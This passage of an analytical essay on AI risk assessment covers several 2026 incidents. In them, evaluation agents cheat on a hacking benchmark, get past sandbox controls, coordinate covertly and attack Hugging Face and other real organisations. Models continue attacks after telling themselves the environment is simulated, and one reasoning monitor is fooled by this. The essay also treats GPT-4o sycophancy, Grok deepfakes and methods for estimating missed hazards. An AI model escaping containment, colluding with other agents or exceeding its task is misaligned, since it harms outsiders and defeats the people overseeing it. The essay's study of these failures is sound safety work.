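The user trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it judged the model partly by the same kind of rating used to train it. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial as well, which makes this a common-cause failure, like the shop's reliance on postcodes.

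In its early assessment, OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial by itself and that combining them caused the problem. It tested the combined model, but not for the behaviour that resulted.

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered pathways that begin with a malicious user. In the pathway that mattered, someone lonely or angry asks for advice in good faith, the model agrees with him, and he acts on it. The assessment had left out both the model's tendency to agree with users and the setting of personal advice. OpenAI acknowledges that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

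People at OpenAI had foreseen the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had discussed it for some time. The company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI did not yet have a test for sycophancy that new versions had to pass, so the hazard was known but unlisted. When the company launched the update despite its testers' doubts, it could not have weighed and accepted the risk, because the testers felt that something was off but nobody had identified what it was.

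After the withdrawal, OpenAI began to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised that problems with hallucination, deception or personality could block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative. Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress.

### An attack that began inside a test

Companies test models before release to find dangers before they harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company during such a test. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so an assessment tied to a release would not have come in time.

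The ExploitGym test measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It relied instead on *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

OpenAI's technical report lists the risks that the controls around these sandboxes were intended to address: unauthorised or uncontrolled connections to the outside, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model does on the network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. As a compromise, it let agents fetch the extra software packages some tasks needed from an internal service, which could itself reach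 the internet.

From 8 July, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through the package service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by another company's customer.

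Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later, and on 20 July it connected the two.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' cheating on ExploitGym. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. OpenAI says that agents looked for solutions online. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, because they had concluded that the scorer would reject an answer they had not earned. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

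#### What the assessment had left out

The internet access is a case of false containment. OpenAI had listed that risk and had built and tested controls against it, but the controls failed because the package service had undiscovered security flaws.

OpenAI seems not to have listed cooperation between agents, since none of the three risks in the technical report involves one agent helping another. The report now warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. Taking HAZOP deviations one at a time has the same limitation. However, OpenAI wrote its description of the risks after the attack, so the description may be tidier than the company's files were in May.

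Cooperation matters because it lets one agent's rare discovery spread to many others. Suppose that 10,000 isolated agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. On average, one gets out and has to do everything else alone. If it can tell the others, hundreds may follow. METR found a similar pattern among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. Only a small share ever used the message board, but of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

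Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others, so an assessor who assumed that each agent would pursue only its own score would also have been wrong. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and some refused to take part. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped over this concern, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

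OpenAI thinks this behaviour spread from ordinary training, which teaches models to work in teams through an official tool. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more frequent as training went on. This evidence existed before July, but OpenAI found it only in the later review.

The assessment also omitted a condition of use. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI refined the monitors in its review knowing about this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one.

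#### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to correct its assumptions before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of the security response still did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
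| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that the package service had been under an intruder's control | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |

Agents were on the internet again one day after the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI comes close to agreeing in its blog post, which accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "should" have led to an earlier response, though the technical report uses "could".

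OpenAI seems to have come closest to accepting a hazard when it decided to resume. By then it knew that agents had taken over a shared service, and it had closed the routes it had found. But it underestimated the hazard. It treated the problem as a faulty service that it had now repaired, and the agents went on to find other faults.

Nobody could have been expected to predict the exact flaws, but this kind of event was foreseeable by 7 July at the latest. By then, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate, reach the internet without permission and seize control of a service. Cheating by agents was also familiar across the industry. The Decoder reported that METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies. It is harder to say that the scale was foreseeable. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, was surprised by the attack and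 called it "absolutely wild".

The evidence about the agents is better than the evidence about the assessment. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read messages and transcripts that the company supplied, but there was so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, so the company is the only source for what it had listed and who knew what in June.

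OpenAI stresses that the conditions were unlike those of its public products and that a research prototype did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards, also took part. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that it accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

### A connection that Anthropic thought was closed

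OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber tests for anything similar and stopped running new ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected.

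- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
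- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

All the runs used a test environment from an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic believed the models had no internet access and told them so, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. This is a purer case of false containment than the one at OpenAI, since the models did not have to break out of anything. It was also easier to foresee, because trying to load a web page from the test machine could have revealed the open connection. Anthropic accepts that careful checks beforehand would have helped.

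In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its security defences, and it moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. It concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Ziosi and colleagues would expect a gap there, where one organisation's system meets another's.

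Routine checks of the records would probably have missed the problem too. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. The problem occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them.

Anthropic searched the runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of others that also had access. It discovered the missed runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

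#### A revised explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It argued that the models had been told they were in a simulation, and so had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew much of this. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote.

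The company now identifies two faults in its models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing a task. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue even when that could cause harm.

In July, Anthropic presented the internal research model's decision to stop its attack as an encouraging sign. When researchers reran that transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked much less often when researchers added them. This suggests that stating the limits clearly might have prevented some of the harm.

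The revision changes which explanation fits. Closing the connection would remove the hazard if the models had only mistaken the internet for a simulation. But if a model tends to carry on regardless, that tendency is a separate cause, and false containment explains only part of what happened.

Anthropic knew about that propensity. Earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, had described milder forms, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. For this link, the evidence suggests that Anthropic had listed and accepted the hazard but underestimated it. The company says the failures were of a known kind, and that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. This is Anthropic's own account, although it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

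### Internet access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its cyber safeguards. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 of them in 10 of its 122 runs. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, AISI found no resulting real-world harm and reported that the model had not escaped its sandbox.

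Of these cases, this one comes closest to a hazard that testers accepted from the start. AISI chose to provide the connection, which made it possible for the model to affect outsiders. It is less clear that anyone had accepted the model exceeding its permissions in one run out of twelve.

Anthropic's incidents involved an accidental internet connection, but this case indicates that Mythos 5 can also act without authorisation online when it is given access deliberately. A developer that prevented only accidental connections would leave this risk in place wherever someone gives the model internet access for good reasons. Many customers do, though they normally get safeguards that AISI had switched off.

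AISI's one in twelve and Anthropic's one in 23,500 are not comparable rates. AISI deliberately provided internet access and counted unsanctioned actions of any kind. Anthropic counted only break-ins, and its total includes runs in which the model may never have found a connection.

### Tests modelled on the incidents

After the incidents, testers began to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task, which ordinary cyber tests had largely ignored. OpenAI built a test of this kind around ExploitGym. When the company added the instructions and software that surround its public products, the rate fell more than a hundredfold. This supports OpenAI's claim that the July attack is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it also means that testers would have learned little about the danger inside the laboratory by testing the public product.

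AISI has tested models in full simulation, where an attack cannot reach anybody. In September 2026, The Next Web reported AISI's results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The tests included simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software they rely on. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed such an attack against targets outside its task without being asked. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

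Completing an attack takes both propensity and capability, so Astra's more than fourfold higher rate of completed attacks could come from attempting them only a little more often and succeeding far more often. Either way, the simulated harm is greater, so it is risky to assume that newer models behave better. Anthropic had cautiously suggested in July that its own incidents fitted a pattern of newer models behaving better.

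Anthropic's later tests show improvement among its own models. It rebuilt parts of the incidents in simulation, including a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Before July, Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, and it expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

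Anthropic also ran its new monitors on the old transcripts. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written persuasively that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor classed its actions as harmless.

The same problem limits the simulations. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. But a model that would stop if the targets were real can produce the same transcript as one that calls its environment simulated whenever doing so lets it continue. A test on the live internet could distinguish the two kinds of model, but it would put outsiders at risk again.

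## People and groups affected but missing from the assessment

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in which Hugging Face had no part. Assessors usually begin with what a system is for and who will use it, so they easily overlook other people and organisations it could affect unless they think to look for them.

### The neighbour at number 14

The refund agent can harm people who have never dealt with the shop, such as Daniel, who lives at 14 Mill Lane. A neighbour writes that her heater did not arrive and that Daniel probably took it, because he has a conviction for theft. The agent refunds her. A month later, another resident of Mill Lane asks where her own parcel is. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the old e-mail, and tells her that a man at number 14 has reportedly been taking parcels, so she warns the rest of the street.

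A company has repeated one customer's suspicion in a message to Mill Lane, and Daniel doesn't know where it came from. The safeguards that would protect the woman who moved away don't help him. Restricting the order search makes no difference because he has no record in the order database, and the second resident would pass any identity check because she is asking about her own parcel.

The shop's grid of tools and people has a cell for the mailbox and outsiders. An assessor who thinks of outsiders only as people who might write in will list fraudsters there and stop. She will include Daniel only if she also considers people whose information might appear in someone else's message. Customers often mention relatives, couriers and former partners without asking them first.

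### Who the standards tell assessors to count

Companies make many of these choices while planning the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues point out that planning determines which impacts a company emphasises and which stakeholders it engages with. A group left out at this stage is already missing when the company starts listing hazards.

One of the documents they review, the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US standards agency NIST, says an organisation should specify why it is developing a system, which features of the setting will matter, and who the relevant stakeholders are. The shop could write "customers and employees" and believe it had answered. Guide 51 is more demanding because it says assessors should identify the product's users and others it affects, but nobody at the shop knows that Daniel exists.

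ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for managing AI risk, goes beyond naming groups by including communication and consultation throughout the risk management process, as other standards in its family do. Unlike a list, the people a company consults may mention others it had not considered. However, the standard dates from 2023, and Ziosi and colleagues class it among those that mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task. The makers of a tool that reads chest X-rays know to consult patients and radiologists. It is much less clear whom the developer of a general-purpose model should consult, or how a shop using such a model could consult everyone its customers might mention.

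### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Many of these images appeared publicly on X, the social network run by xAI's sister company X Corp. This harmed the people in the photographs, and it could happen to them even if they had no account with either company.

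The most detailed account of what the companies had assessed beforehand is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. People could use Grok through a version inside X provided by X Corp., through xAI's separate app and website, or by addressing @Grok, an xAI account on X that replied in the conversation. Images that @Grok posted in public conversations were public by default, while images made with the other two versions were visible only to the user unless they shared a link.

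The companies added image features over about a year, and their privacy assessments did not keep up:

| Date | What changed | What the privacy assessments covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI introduced Aurora, its own image model | X Corp.'s covered Aurora |
| March–April 2025 | The @Grok account began to make images, then to edit them | xAI's covered Grok in general, with no assessment of @Grok |
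| July 2025 | Grok Imagine replaced Aurora and kept faces closer to the original photograph | X Corp. did not add Grok Imagine until March 2026 |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, including other people's | X Corp.'s still covered only Aurora |

The companies began investigating on 28 December. xAI blocked requests for such images on the @Grok account on 8 January, and on the other versions on 14 January. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, welcomed X's statement that it had acted but kept its own investigation open.

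Nobody knows exactly how many images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at about 1.8 million. The Canadian office took no position on the number but concluded that the images existed, which the companies had not denied.

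X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That figure covers one country and one of the two companies, so it can't be compared with the worldwide estimates. It is also a poor measure of harm because the woman in a photograph can report an image only if she knows it exists.

### What xAI and X Corp. had considered

xAI had thought of the hazard. Its privacy assessment noted that someone could use the model to generate photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. One of the controls it described was a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in. Heavy users would then need an account, which xAI could ban. Given its existing safeguards, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised images of real people as a "low" risk.

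This reasoning works fairly well against a few determined offenders. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI had not considered that a large number of users might do it. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards stop all but one in 10,000 attempts. With 100,000 attempts a year, ten images get through, and "periodic" is a fair description. If there are 100 million attempts in a fortnight, the same safeguards let 10,000 through. In practice they would probably do worse, since people who see an image in a public conversation may try to make one like it.

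xAI also explained why it had not assessed the @Grok account separately. The account involved no new processing of data, it said, and merely gave people another way to reach two existing services, one that made images and one that posted them. The Canadian office accepted that the processing was the same but thought xAI should have assessed the account anyway, because everyone with access to the conversation could see the result.

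The office has the better argument. A user who makes an image in the app must still decide to share it, whereas asking @Grok for one in a public conversation also publishes it. A privacy assessor who compares only what happens to the data will see the two systems as identical and miss a large difference for the person in the photograph.

X Corp.'s assessment had a more ordinary gap because it covered a model that xAI then replaced. The new model was better at keeping a face recognisable, which is useful for restoring a family photograph but also makes a fake image of a real person more damaging. X Corp. said it had carried out a security assessment when it integrated Grok, so the privacy documents may not show everything the companies considered.

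This is mostly a case of false containment, because xAI had listed the hazard but overestimated its safeguards. Neither company reassessed the hazard closely enough when the features changed. The commissioner found that both had broken the law because they lacked valid consent from the people depicted and a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. The companies disagreed, saying that such images have no place on their platforms, that they were taking all reasonable steps, and that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. X Corp. added that its measures had roughly halved Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations". The office replied that there was no way to tell what the original total was.

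### Children as users and children in photographs

The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess *systemic* risks from their services, such as the spread of illegal content. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because each version is either part of X's service or a related system.

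One of the reports described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also found that X's reports dealt with the protection of minors mostly through age checks and minors' access to the platform. That approach treats children as users to be kept away from certain content. It can easily miss a child whose photograph is altered by a stranger and who may be too young to have an account.

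Her conclusions come from her own study, which was still forthcoming when she wrote. The European Commission has not yet ruled on the matter. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. It is also checking whether X sent the Commission a special risk report on those functions before deploying them, as the law requires for changes with a critical impact on a platform's risks.

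### Who counts under three laws

Regulators in Canada, Britain and the EU have all investigated the same images, but their laws start from different people:

| Law | Whose harm it starts from | What limits the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's privacy law | Anyone identifiable in the image, user or not | The commissioner cannot issue orders |
| UK Online Safety Act | People who use the service or might see illegal content on it | It does not cover most images that a chatbot makes in private |
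| EU Digital Services Act | The public, through risks such as illegal content and gender-based violence | The platform first decides what its report covers |

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), they must also update that assessment before making any significant change to the service. This also protects the people in the images, since fewer viewers means less humiliation, and platforms must manage the risk that someone will use their services to commit intimate image abuse. But the protection depends on where the image appears. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service was used to create illegal images. The Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a private exchange without searching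 the internet, unless they are pornographic.

Suppose a man makes such an image of a woman in the app and emails it to her employer. She may lose her job even though no other user of the app has seen it. An assessor who used only the Online Safety Act as a checklist would miss her. Other British laws fill part of this gap. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create or request such an image, and the data protection regulator is investigating how the companies developed and deployed Grok.

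According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the British case was still open in mid-October, and Ofcom had made no finding on whether X's assessment of illegal content was good enough. Ofcom had decided not to pursue X's duties towards children for the time being so it could concentrate on illegal content.

Canada's law is the clearest about who is protected, since it covers people in photographs whether or not they use X. Its enforcement is weaker because the privacy commissioner has no power to order compliance, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada explains in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They declined, though they accepted other recommendations, including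 independent audits.

In December 2026 the EU began to ban AI tools that "nudify" people. Such a ban protects people in photographs even if a platform's assessment would have left them out, but it can cover only harms legislators already know about. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best way forward while regulators have yet to enforce existing ones vigorously.

### Harm with no single event or victim

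Each of Grok's images shows a particular person, so an investigator who finds one can start to identify who was harmed. Other harms can't be traced this way. If women stopped posting photographs of themselves because anyone could alter them, no assessor could name a particular victim or say what day the harm happened.

The refund agent could cause a harm of this kind if many shops use the same model. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2% of genuine claims from people who write fluent English and 3% from people who don't. A shop that receives 400 genuine claims a year from the second group would wrongly refuse 12 of them instead of 8. Chance could easily produce a difference of four, so nobody at the shop would notice. Across 5,000 similar shops, the difference adds up to 20,000 extra wrongful refusals a year.

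A shared model can also concentrate the harm on the same people. Suppose a man makes a claim at each of three shops, and each shop wrongly refuses one claimant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three wrongly refuse him is one in a thousand. If all three use the same model, and its mistakes depend on how a claimant writes, the chance is close to one in ten. A test at any single shop would find the same error rate in both cases.

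Such harms fit awkwardly into a list of pathways, where one missing link is enough to stop a pathway. When harm builds up from many small contributions, the condition looks more like this:

harm occurs if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ is at least *T*

Here each *x* is one shop's contribution, and *T* is the total at which the harm becomes serious. If the sum is well above *T*, the harm would occur even if any one shop contributed nothing. If all 5,000 shops ruled out the hazard for that reason, each would be right about its own share, but the harm would continue.

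An assessor can still write a pathway if she considers the whole market. The pathway has three conditions: thousands of shops use the same model, the model treats some writers worse, and nobody compares refusals across shops. Each condition is a proper link because changing it would prevent or reveal the harm. So a list can include accumulated harm, but the shop can't easily write that entry because it sees only its own twelve refusals.

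A list also represents the size of such a harm poorly. It would have the same entry for 19,000 refusals as for 20,000, although the difference affects a thousand people. Like a fishbone diagram, it does not show feedback. People who expect a refusal may stop claiming, which would make the agent's record look better.

### Whether accumulated harm belongs in a product assessment

A strong objection is that governments should deal with these effects through public policy, and companies should leave them out of product assessments. A shop with four employees cannot study the whole retail market. Its manager also has no special authority to decide how much unequal treatment a society should tolerate, which is a political question.

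Air pollution shows how the work can be divided. Public bodies measure the air across a city and set a limit for each car's exhaust, so the manufacturer can test one car against that limit without modelling the city. This kind of product assessment is possible only after somebody else has calculated how much each product may contribute, and the shop has no such limit for refusals.

The reply is less convincing for the model's supplier. If the shops share their records, the supplier can compare refusals across all 5,000 shops and correct the fault once for everybody. The European code already calls for developers to assess risks that spread through the businesses building on their models, and the Digital Services Act gives large platforms a comparable duty. Both use companies' own assessments as a tool of public policy, so company assessments and public policy are not really alternatives.

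That arrangement depends on what a company chooses to include, as Vergnolle's account of X's reports shows. Publishing the assessments provides a partial check. Scott and Jahangir helped to build a public library, described in their *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), where people can search the platforms' risk assessments and audits with an AI assistant and get page references to the originals. A group that suspects a platform has overlooked it could use such a library to find out in an afternoon, but people who don't know that the platform affects them have no reason to search.

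### Who writes the list

The people who compile a list of AI risks influence which affected groups it covers. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that these lists look objective but result from human choices about what to name, measure and address. Companies' lists often serve operational needs, such as setting priorities and meeting regulations. Words like "mitigation" and "safeguard" direct attention to what engineers can fix, and away from rights, accountability and what a company owes to people it has harmed.

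They give the Hugging Face attack as an example. Early accounts focused on runaway models more than on the choices people made in designing the test or what the attack meant for users and developers. If people think of a risk as something inside a model, they will naturally leave it to the companies and experts who test models.

The Grok case supports part of this criticism. One control in xAI's assessment was to limit requests and ban accounts, which deals with the people who make the images. Neither company had a process for obtaining consent from the people shown in them. But a rights-based method is not enough by itself, because a company could write its assessment in the language of rights and still overlook a child in a photograph. Both companies had carried out a privacy impact assessment, which is meant to protect a right, and both documents left out important parts of the problem.

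In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) developed a method for spotting harms before a system is built, by comparing the performance a task needs with the performance a model can realistically achieve. They analysed 774 cases, including 261 cases of harm; the rest were widely used applications and industry case studies. They excluded deliberate misuse, including deepfake pornography, because they were studying systems that cause harm when used as intended. Their analysis therefore leaves out people harmed by deliberate misuse.

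That is a reasonable limit for one study, but a team using only this method would probably not find the harm Grok caused. Grok Imagine produced what its users wanted, and its better rendering of faces made the images worse for the people in them. Saxena and colleagues also tested their method with about 20 academic researchers, five data scientists and three designers, who could judge whether it was clear and useful to a design team. Someone harmed by an AI system might have noticed different omissions.

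### Inviting affected people to help

If a hazard list reflects the people who write it, a company could invite affected people to help. The main argument for this is that they may know of hazards the company's own staff might never think of. A worker at a domestic violence charity could tell the shop that women who have left violent partners worry about deliveries, because a parcel needs a real address. She could say this without knowing how a language model works, and the staff could then add the order search to the list in the first hour. Another argument is fairness, since the people who bear a risk should have some say in whether others impose it on them.

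Consultation may improve the list of hazards without changing any decision. To find out, the shop could record which hazards it learned of only through consultation, and how many of those led it to remove a tool, restrict a permission or delay the launch. If none did, the consultation protected nobody. In the Canadian case, a regulator that had completed an investigation could not persuade two companies to suspend their image tool, and a charity commenting on a draft would usually have less influence. But changes are easier before launch, when they would not disappoint paying users.

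A developer cannot hold a workshop for every group its model might affect, and the shop can barely spare one employee for an afternoon. With limited time and money, it makes sense to start with the groups who stand to lose most and can do least to protect themselves. For the shop, one phone call to the charity would probably achieve more than a survey of a thousand satisfied customers.

*Representativeness* is a harder problem. The people who attend a meeting have the time to come and feel safe enough to speak, and a woman in hiding may have neither. A charity can speak for her to some extent, but it mostly knows the people who ask it for help. One person also can't speak for everyone in a group. Representativeness matters a great deal if the company wants a vote on whether a risk is acceptable, but it matters less for identifying hazards, because one person who describes a real pathway to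 harm is enough to put it on the list, however unusual her experience.

Outsiders can help identify hazards even if, as people also object, they lack the expertise to judge AI systems. They may exaggerate an unlikely danger, but the later analysis is meant to correct that. They may also miss a danger that depends on technical details, such as the agent receiving the whole order record when the screen shows only half of it, but engineers can look for those faults themselves. The shop would be making a mistake only if it replaced its own list with the charity's, or asked the charity to confirm that a safeguard works.

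Consultation can't easily reach people nobody has thought of, because someone has to decide whom to invite. The shop would not have invited Daniel, but it might have learned about people in his position by speaking to an organisation that helps people with criminal convictions. Its staff would know how quickly an old offence can make a man the first suspect when a parcel goes missing.

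## Ways to find and limit what the list has missed

A call to a charity may add entries to the shop's list, but the staff still won't know how many are missing. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a pond they cannot drain, and software engineers now use their solution too.

### Estimating what is missing

The method is *capture-recapture*. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. She then takes a second catch and counts how many fish carry a mark. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish. In software inspection, reviewers read the same document separately, and a defect that two of them find corresponds to a marked fish that is caught again.

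Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its own 30 entries make up half of the total:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have listed 50 different hazards (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are missing and coverage is about 83 per cent.

The formula assumes that the hazards the first team found were no easier for the second team to find than the rest, which is doubtful. Suppose both teams consist of software engineers, and 40 of the 100 hazards that exist depend on things these engineers would never think of, such as household chemistry or how people in hiding receive parcels. Both teams can find only the other 60, so the formula gives a total of 60. If the teams have found 50 hazards between them, they will believe they have found 83 per cent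 of the total when they have found 50 per cent.

The estimate comes out too low even if no hazard is completely invisible. Say each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of 50 obvious hazards, and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of 50 obscure ones. On average each team lists 45, and about 32.5 appear on both lists:

45 × 45 / 32.5 ≈ 62

The teams still have more than 40 hazards to find, although the total they have found, between 57 and 58, suggests that only about five are left.

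The estimate can also be too high when the teams have different expertise. If one team knows chemistry and the other knows privacy law, they may have only 5 entries in common, which gives a total of 240. The estimate also depends on which entries are judged to match. "The agent reveals addresses" and "the search covers everyone's orders" could be one hazard or two. In the first example, a generous judge who found 24 matches would get a total of 50, and a strict one who found 15 would get 80.

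Capture-recapture can therefore suggest that a list is incomplete, but it can't show that a list is complete. If the lists from two similar teams barely overlap, both teams have probably missed a lot. If the lists overlap almost completely, the teams may have found nearly every hazard, or they may just think alike.

### Widening the search

A second team is useful even if nobody calculates anything from its list. It should finish before it sees the first team's work, because people who have read a list tend to check its entries and add variations on them. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's inability argument did their own pathway analysis and found routes to harm that needed neither stealth nor awareness.

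A second team whose members know different things from the first helps find more hazards, but it is poorly suited to estimating how many remain, because the estimate needs both teams to have similar chances of finding each hazard. The shop should choose its second team to find more hazards. A delivery driver and someone from the domestic violence charity would probably add more than two further software engineers.

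Open-ended red teaming widens the search by having testers start from the system's behaviour instead of a diagram. A developer gives them access, time and a broad instruction, such as "find something that would make us delay the launch". They try odd requests, follow up whatever surprises them and record what they did. Somebody then has to turn each finding into a harm pathway before it can go on the list. OpenAI's testers had a vague sense that GPT-4o's behaviour was off, but nobody turned it into an entry on a list.

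Testers also see very little of what a system will do. If a model behaves dangerously once in 10,000 conversations, a tester who holds 300 conversations has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03). *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) says that such testing also depends on the prompts and settings the testers think of, and that even open-ended tests may not reveal abilities a model conceals.

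Incident databases supply cases that nobody on the team would have thought of. They are useful for finding kinds of harm but unreliable for estimating how often each occurs. Suppose that in one year, agents used by shops wrongly disclose 1,000 addresses and have 40 public breakdowns. Victims notice and report one disclosure in 200, while journalists cover half the breakdowns. The database then contains 5 disclosures and 20 breakdowns, although disclosures were 25 times as common.

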